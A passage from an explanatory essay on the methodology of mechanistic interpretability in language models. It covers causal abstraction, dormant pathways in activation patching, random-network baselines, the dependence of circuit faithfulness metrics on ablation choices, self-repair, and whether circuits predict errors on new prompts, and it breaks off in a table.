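5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use.

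In the original method the map is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The search rewards any map that produces the algorithm's answers, whether or not the network ordinarily uses the new coordinates.

### A map that carries out the algorithm

Causal abstraction, the theory behind these swaps, doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen if it could be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

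- The inputs form a countable set, as all finite pieces of text do.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give every step of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why the theorem holds. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap. It can then set the activations to values that make the network output that answer, even though the map has done the algorithm's computation.

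The theorem proves that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, the network had to decide whether the items in each of two pairs were equal, then say whether the two answers agreed. With linear maps, swaps worked much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With a powerful non-linear map, swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% even in untrained networks, on a task with only two possible answers.

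The researchers also tried indirect object identification on Pythia, a family of public language models. The algorithm notes which of the two names occurs again and answers with the other. They could align this algorithm with models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, even though those models never learned the task. Alignments with untrained models scored 100% at every size tested, up to 410 million parameters. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

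The non-linear maps sometimes failed. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have succeeded, because the network's activations seem to contain the item.

A failure on the name task is more useful: the map scored low when the test prompts contained names that were not in its training data. The perfect scores on untrained models had also come from held-out prompts, but those prompts used names from that data. The usual held-out test therefore let a map that had memorised names pass as an explanation, and testing a prediction about new names revealed the memorisation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

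The other remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map is much less able to carry out the algorithm itself, so a network that doesn't use the algorithm can fail the test. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training.

This restriction adds an auxiliary assumption that the network stores the relevant values linearly, so a swap may fail because that assumption is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a causal variable, but it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts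 non-linearly. That is compatible with the lack of known cases in large language models, because a network can encode a concept without using it.

Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they recommend judging case by case. A researcher who does that should at least choose the kind of map before seeing which one succeeds.

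### A swap that works through an idle pathway

Even a linear map can find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how with a tiny network whose output equals its input. The network copies its input to hidden units 1 and 3, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

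Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7. The hidden units have the values 3, 0 and 3 in the base run, and 7, 0 and 7 in the source run. The network carries its answer through unit 3, and copying that unit's value from the source run changes the output to 7, as expected.

The experimenter could instead swap the sum of units 1 and 2, which is 3 in the base and 7 in the source. Keeping the base's difference of 3 while changing the sum to 7 sets the units to 5 and 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the true carrier.

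| Copied from the source run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | 3, 0, 7 | 7 |
| Unit 1 | 7, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Units 1 and 2, separately | 7, 0, 3 | 3 |
| The sum of units 1 and 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 7 |

Of the two units, only unit 1 varies with the input, and only unit 2 can affect the output. Swapping their sum uses the variation in unit 1 to push unit 2 to a value it never has in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. In the fifth row, copying both units completely has no effect, which reveals the dormant pathway.

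They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one of the two names, mainly by its position in the sentence. The MLP in the eighth layer lies between these groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributed little. The network reduces this MLP's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in the space of those activations can't affect the output.

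Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in this MLP, then patched along it between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They did the same for the running list of numbers after that layer, which carries everything the heads have added so far. They measured success by how much the patch lowered the logit difference. A reduction above 100% meant that the network on average preferred the wrong name after the patch.

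| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the MLP | Reduction in the running list |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is whatever cannot affect the output. No part of the running list is completely disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that the name movers don't use when directing their attention. The direction in the running list passed both checks, and the one in the MLP failed both. Replacing one direction within the MLP activation had cut the logit difference almost in half, but replacing the whole activation slightly helped the right answer.

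Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still worked, so these tests didn't expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on new names because it had memorised names, but a dormant pathway exists whatever the names are. A prediction can therefore generalise well and still rest on the wrong mechanism. Exposing the wrong mechanism in this case required a different intervention, for which the rival mechanisms implied different results.

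The same problem may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing layers that don't seem to store it. Such an edit changes the parameters of one MLP, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits in the larger GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the network stored the fact.

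In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection is right about the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that describing its hidden units with different axes makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial there. In GPT-2, however, a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the running list. Anyone who dismisses the distinction in GPT-2 on these grounds has to ignore the boundaries between components, and so can't also claim that a particular MLP carries the information.

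Another possible defence of the direction in the MLP is that the layer might carry the position information along two directions whose effects normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as a possible description but find it implausible, since they expect almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a pair. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's parameters with random numbers, so the patch doesn't demonstrate anything the MLP learned in training.

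### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods can find apparent explanations in randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

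Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. In the exclusive-or study, researchers found several incompatible explanations even for random networks.

An untrained network can preserve a lot of information about its input. A probe on it may therefore detect which words a film review contains, and some words are good evidence of whether the review is favourable. Méloux and colleagues found activations in a random version of BERT that correlated with the sentiment of reviews, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance.

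They propose running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

One test compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 randomised copies. Every layer of the trained model seemed to contain information about sentiment when compared with guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers remained significant in the comparison with the copies.

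With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If one copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 9.5% and the finding misses the usual 5% threshold. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing relevant, and BERT's advantage over the copies grew in later layers. More copies would make the test more informative.

Beating a random network is also a very low bar, as the researchers say. The rival that matters most is usually another mechanism that training could have produced. Two algorithms for exclusive-or could both beat every random network and still score the same.

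More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. One question might be how the output will change if they disable a certain head. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over all the questions, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that minimum. Researchers would also report their uncertainty, for example by giving all the circuits that fit about equally well instead of a single favourite.

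Sutter and colleagues allowed so many maps that nearly every algorithm fitted, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In the GPT-2 example, patching along one direction couldn't distinguish two rival mechanisms, but testing the whole MLP could. More varied tests require more experiments, however, and considering fewer explanations risks excluding the right one.

The proposal also separates an effect from its interpretation. A specified patch changes the output by a definite amount, but there may be no definite answer to whether the mechanism is in the patched component, because another component might be able to do the same job. Méloux and colleagues present the framework as tentative, and their experiments apply only the random-network test, and only to probes. They haven't yet shown that the framework would produce a well-identified explanation of a language model.

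### When several descriptions can coexist

Many philosophers would not be troubled by 85 circuits, because they don't expect a complex system to have only one correct explanation. A physicist and a physiologist can describe the same heartbeat differently without either being wrong. Méloux and colleagues accept this in both papers. But in the exclusive-or study, they fixed the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it, so the competing explanations were all answers to the same question. In their later paper, they argue that researchers may choose their purpose freely, but how well an explanation serves that purpose is a matter of fact.

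Researchers can make a prediction without choosing among the surviving explanations if all of them imply it. Suppose 20 circuits reproduce a language model's answers equally well, and each implies that adding a third name to the sentence will raise the error rate above 30%. If the rate stays at 5%, the result counts against all 20.

If ten of the circuits imply a rise and ten imply no change, a researcher who endorses the whole set hasn't predicted which will happen, because either result will fit ten circuits. Picking the successful ones afterwards is accommodation, even if someone wrote down every circuit beforehand. The researcher can still use the disagreement to design an experiment that will eliminate half the circuits.

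The two exclusive-or algorithms also imply different results for some swaps. In one such swap, the base inputs are 0 and 0 and the source inputs are 1 and 1. The first algorithm calculates whether at least one input is 1, so copying that value from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 0 to 1. The second algorithm calculates whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both values are 0 in both runs, so swapping either should leave the answer at 0. Neurons that pass every swap test for that value in the first algorithm therefore can't also pass every swap test for either value in the second.

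Two rival algorithms can both pass their swap tests if they use different neurons, and both may then describe something real about a redundant network. Each remains testable if the researcher names the neurons in advance. The claim that the network uses the first algorithm *somewhere* is much harder to refute, because its defender can propose another place after every failed swap.

Even if both mechanisms can exist in the same network, the evidence counts against the claim that GPT-2's eighth-layer MLP normally carries the position of the names. If it did, replacing the whole MLP activation should push the network towards the wrong name, unless some other effect cancelled the change. The rival account implies little or no push in that direction. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the activation, the network's confidence in the right name rose slightly.

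## How far the verdict depends on the experimenter's choices

Makelov and colleagues got opposite results from two ways of patching the same MLP, but they could explain why, so they knew which result to trust. If a researcher can turn a failed test into a successful one by changing the ablation method or the metric, and can't explain why the results differ, they have learned little about the mechanism from either result.

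The choice of method adds what Meehl calls an auxiliary assumption. A researcher who tests a circuit by ablating everything else has to assume that the ablation removes whatever the rest of the network contributes to the task and disturbs nothing else. If the circuit fails, its defenders can blame the ablation. Exact access lets anyone check that excuse by repeating the test with a different ablation, but it also makes it easy to try ten ablations and publish only the result most favorable to the circuit.

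*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how networks learn group multiplication. A third study later concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want a public record of replications, criticisms and negative results that researchers could use to work out common guidelines.

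### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. They list six choices an experimenter must make, including what to ablate, what to replace it with, and at which words to do so. The options they list give 384 combinations, though not all of them make sense. No two of the seven published studies they compared had used the same combination.

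Wang and colleagues got their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads, treating each head separately at each position in the sentence. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and others.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
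| Ignore word positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than on the other prompts |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Arithmetic explains the last row of the table. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The percentage can be enormous when the full network's logit difference is close to zero, which probably explains why a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands. This is a good reason to average first, as Wang and colleagues did. But scores also varied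 a lot on less extreme prompts, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the network on average while being far too high on some prompts and far too low on others.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, so a test of it should ablate connections at particular words. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more sharply than the full network did. The published score of 87% had indicated that the circuit separated them less sharply.

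Other choices change the question being tested. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network that wasn't trained. A compiler called Tracr had produced its parameters from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the network reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but it is if the test sets the activation to zero, which destroys the position information. An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding programs had defined the correct circuit by zeroing activations, while the programs searched by replacing them, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, all three programs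 recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name should use zero ablation, and one who wants to know only how it picks between two names should use mean ablation. On this view, a circuit can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction, provided the researcher said beforehand which task the circuit was meant to explain.

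A researcher can also choose how much of the network to include in a circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a faithfulness of 1 means that a circuit matches the full network. A circuit in the small model Pythia-70m scored 3.48 on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence, and a circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07 on another type. Faithfulness approached 1 as the researchers added features with smaller effects, but not steadily. A researcher could therefore stop at a size where the score is near 1, even if a slightly larger circuit would match the network less well.

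### Noise, swaps and probabilities

A year earlier, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied similar problems with activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The method needs a corrupted prompt, and they compared two ways of making one. Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent a key word. Others replace the word with a similar one, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

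Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, and that it hardly stood out with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swaps gave the sharper peak.

They also looked for the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They counted a head as detected if patching it had an effect on the probability of the right name that was more than two standard deviations from the average effect across heads.

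| Group of heads | Detected with noise | Detected with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method detected six of these 13 heads, but at most four can have been the same.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing information. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, their attention is split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise.

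The choice of metric explains why swaps missed one of the negative name movers. After a swap, the network gave the original right name an average probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than about 3 percentage points. A head had to lower it by 2.7 points to count as detected, and this one lowered it by 2.2. When the effect was measured by the logit difference, which can fall below zero, swaps detected both negative heads. A researcher's prediction that this head suppresses the right name would have failed the test based on probability almost regardless of whether it was true.

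Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and the logit difference. Their reasons don't depend on how any circuit scores, so a researcher can settle both choices before running the test. Choosing which word to corrupt is harder. Corrupting the second mention of the giver missed most of the name movers, but changing both names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every technique. Different corruptions trace different information through the network, so a null result from one is weak evidence that a head does nothing.

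### Activations outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that ordinary patching, like noise, can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and two runs give the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that enough patches will leave the normal range whatever its shape, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

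They then measured how three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search, alter activations. With all three, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by up to 15.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless to many claims if the change doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show when it does harm. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active, and otherwise to class B. Normal class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no normal input activates the third. A researcher takes the average difference between class-A and class-B activations and adds it to a class-B activation. The answer changes to A, as it should if that difference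 represents the class. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the change comes entirely from the third unit. Moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two normal class-A activations turns that unit off, and the answer goes back to B.

This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found, where a correct prediction also rested on the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the same patch looks correct in some contexts and produces an unrelated third answer in others. Ruling out such failures would require testing every context.

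As a partial remedy, they adjust the search for swaps so that it favours activations close to normal ones with the same stored values. On simulated data with ten classes, the usual search succeeded on 99.7% of swaps and the adjusted one on 99.9%. The swapped activations were 0.032 from the normal ones with the usual search and 0.007 with the adjusted one, a more than fourfold difference that a researcher could barely have guessed from the success rates. Larger distances also went with lower success on classes outside the search.

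The simulation is very simple, and Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is reduced. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. But if researchers report the distance, readers can at least check the assumption that the intervention left the network in a normal state.

### Searches that return different circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Newer programs score every connection by how much it affects the answer and keep those with the highest scores. Exact scoring requires separate runs for every connection on every prompt, so they usually estimate the scores from gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a tiny change.

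Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts and settings. They drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and ran the whole search again on each sample. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

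The average overlap was 0.561 over three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The average was about 0.79 when the researchers generated new sets of prompts and about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

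Changing the settings altered the circuits more. In the greater-than task, a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should be completed with a number above 73. Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit for this task in one of the Llama models, using seven combinations of settings. Six of the circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full network on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet one of them had 10 connections and another had 28, and their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared only three. The circuits for indirect object identification also overlapped little, but this is less worrying because each disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a serious candidate.

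Better estimates would remove only part of this instability. When the researchers calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across prompts was still about half its average effect. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the average.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, since more prompts might make the circuits agree. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. They tested one family of search programs, so the figures don't apply directly to circuits found by hand. With these programs, a prediction derived from a single run may depend on which prompts were sampled, so it would be safer to derive it from the connections that appear in nearly every run.

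### Components that compensate

An ablation can also fail to show an effect because the network partly compensates for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup name movers were the first known case. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in how language models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They found this even in models trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a practice that might lead a network to develop backups.

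*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to measure self-repair. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later in the network reacts, removing that contribution lowers the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have repaired the other 1.5. The researchers ablated heads one at a time in several models, including Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens. The models partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers.

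A component that normally lowers the right answer's score can compensate for a removal by lowering it less, so the repair doesn't require a spare part that takes over the job. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when GPT-2 small's three name movers were removed, 39% of the repair came from the two negative name movers.

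Self-repair can weaken the evidence from a null result, as an invented example shows. A researcher gives a 50% chance to the claim that a head does a certain job. If the claim is false, ablating the head has a 95% chance of showing little effect. If the claim is true and there is no self-repair, that chance is only 5%, so a null result would lower the claim's probability to 5%. If self-repair would hide the effect 40% of the time, the same result would lower it only to about 30%.

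Researchers can make the null result stronger evidence by measuring the head's direct contribution, or by holding later components at their normal values during the ablation so that they can't compensate. But the second method combines activations that don't normally occur together, which is the problem Grant and colleagues describe.

### One set of tests for six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead defined three statistical tests, each with a stated threshold, and applied them to six circuits from earlier work. Two belong to networks compiled with Tracr. The others are for induction, indirect object identification, greater-than, and a docstring task, in which a small network fills in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

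In each test, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the data do not reject it. This reverses the procedure that Meehl criticised, so more data make it harder for an imperfect circuit to pass, as they do for an imperfect theory in physics. But a circuit can pass because the test had too little data to detect a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often that happens.

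- *Equivalence.* The circuit should do the task as well as the full network. If Δ is the circuit's score on an input minus the network's, the null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1. The circuit should therefore beat the network on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- *Independence.* With the circuit knocked out, the remainder of the network should have no information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full network's scores on the same inputs.
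- *Minimality.* The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit, assume that these are useless, and record how much the score changes when they remove a connection from one of them. The null hypothesis for each real connection is that removing it changes the score by more than this at least 90% of the time. One clear exception is enough to fail the circuit.

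| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues write that only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stood out from random ones.

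None of the circuits from trained networks came close to equivalence. The indirect object circuit scored higher than the full network on 24% of inputs, and the others did so on 10% or fewer. But the test counts only how often the circuit scores higher, not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every input would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. An exact copy never scores higher than the original, so Shi and colleagues couldn't apply the test to the compiled circuits, which are equivalent by design.

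The independence results also suggest that a circuit can fail because of a very slight dependence. Induction, docstring and indirect object identification all scored 0.001 on the researchers' measure of dependence, yet induction passed with a p-value of 0.669 and the other two failed at 0.01. Greater-than scored 0.000 to three decimal places and still failed. However, the scores aren't strictly comparable between tasks.

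Shi and colleagues also ran looser tests against random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their network's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 90%. The 90% test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a 90% chance, the circuit will include all 20 only about 12% of the time.

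In a second, looser test, Shi and colleagues knocked circuits out. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, removing the docstring circuit no longer did notably more damage. For indirect object identification and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the network. This happened when they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The ablation method therefore affected the result even with the hypotheses and thresholds fixed. They conclude that knocking out a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

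### What a failed test refutes

The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed tests of whether they describe their mechanisms completely and include nothing superfluous, but much of what researchers claim about them could still be true. The failure of minimality is the easiest to repair, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first circuit and 50% from the second with little change in faithfulness. A failure of independence shows that something outside the circuit can contribute to the task, but that might be a component that takes over only once the circuit is removed. The failure of equivalence is more serious, since it suggests that the full network regularly uses something the circuit lacks.

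None of the three tests checks what the parts of a circuit do. A circuit could pass them all even if researchers had misdescribed every head in it. Wang and colleagues could also be right that the name movers copy the remaining name, even though their circuit failed all three tests.

A defender can therefore fall back on the claim that the circuit is an important part of the mechanism, which is more plausible but fits almost any result short of total failure. To make the claim risky again, the defender would have to say how much of the mechanism the circuit leaves out, for example by predicting that it will recover between 80% and 90% of the logit difference on new prompts under a specified ablation.

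## Whether circuits predict behaviour on new inputs

Such a prediction is more or less risky depending on how the new prompts differ from the old ones. Researchers use "new" for at least three kinds of prompt.

- *Fresh samples* use the same templates as before, with different names, places or objects.
- *Altered prompts* set the same task in another form, such as a different language or a story followed by a question.
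- *Targeted prompts* are ones on which the claimed mechanism implies that the network will fail.

Fresh samples are a weak test because we can already predict the result from the network's past performance. Altered prompts are a harder test, since an explanation that fits only the original templates may fail on them. But we would also expect the network to keep answering correctly if it had learned the task by some other mechanism. Targeted prompts are the riskiest test because the proposed mechanism implies that the network will fail on them, while its past performance suggests that it will succeed. If the network didn't use that mechanism, we would have little reason to expect it to fail on exactly those prompts.

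However, a prediction that errors will become more common is only directional, and language models make mistakes on many kinds of unusual text. Researchers can make the prediction riskier by saying how often the network will fail or which wrong answer it will give. They can also test a similar change that should not cause more errors if they are right about the mechanism.

### Repeating the other name

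Wang and colleagues summarise their circuit for indirect object identification as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, remove any that occur more than once, and output the remaining name. If both names occur twice, no name remains. They therefore wrote prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives Mary something. In a control set, the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

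| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra mention of Mary made errors more than 30 times as common. At the average logit difference, the right name was about 3.4 times as probable as the wrong one, down from about 35 times. In the control, an extra mention of John slightly improved the network's performance, so the errors can't be explained by any extra sentence confusing the network.

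The algorithm predicted the direction of this change but not its size. Choosing between the two names at random would have made the network wrong about half the time, but it was wrong less than a quarter of the time, so something still favoured the right name. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They had not seen this pattern on ordinary prompts, and they say they don't fully understand how the network handles the new ones.

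They also concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. That seems right, because the task is to find the name that occurs once, and anyone who describes it that way may wonder what happens when both names occur twice. But a person guessing from the text alone might equally have expected another mention of Mary to make "Mary" more likely. The circuit gave a reason to expect the opposite. That counts somewhat in its favour, though less than a correct forecast of the error rate would.

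### Counting brackets by averaging

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, derived two kinds of failure from one circuit. These OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes circuits easier to read. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about as well.

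In one task, the model has to close a Python list, using one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found a three-step circuit that determines how many brackets the model outputs.

1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text so far, so it outputs the average of these marks. The model uses this average as its measure of how deeply the list is nested.
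3. A later head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on how much other text there is. In an invented example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written |
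|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 15 | 0.27 | Two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues produced both errors in the real model. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets caused it to close a flat list with two brackets. It closed a very long nested list with only one. This long-list error occurred in both the circuit and the complete model, and it closely tracked the size of the stored average.

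A programmer could probably have guessed that stray brackets in a comment would cause a small model to make errors. Many people would also expect a small model to make mistakes on long lists, but the averaging mechanism implies which long lists will cause them. The model should write too few closing brackets for long nested lists but handle long flat lists correctly, because extra text only pushes a flat list's average further below the threshold. Someone who didn't know the circuit would have little reason to expect that difference, so comparing error rates on the two kinds of list would be a risky test.

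The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. Dense models may average their brackets too, but models with different mechanisms may also fail on long lists. If they do, the failure was fairly likely even if the researchers had misread this circuit. The link between the errors and the stored average is better evidence for their reading, because most rival mechanisms wouldn't produce it.

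These attacks are hard to compare with the one on GPT-2 because the main text doesn't give their success rate. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so for now this kind of circuit is available only in small models.

### Judging whether an answer is right

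People who use a language model would like to know whether its answer to a particular prompt is right, including when nobody designed the prompt to make it fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether known mechanisms help with this. It mainly uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on five tasks.

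| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that occurs once | Chinese names; a story followed by a question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | Another currency sign; typos |
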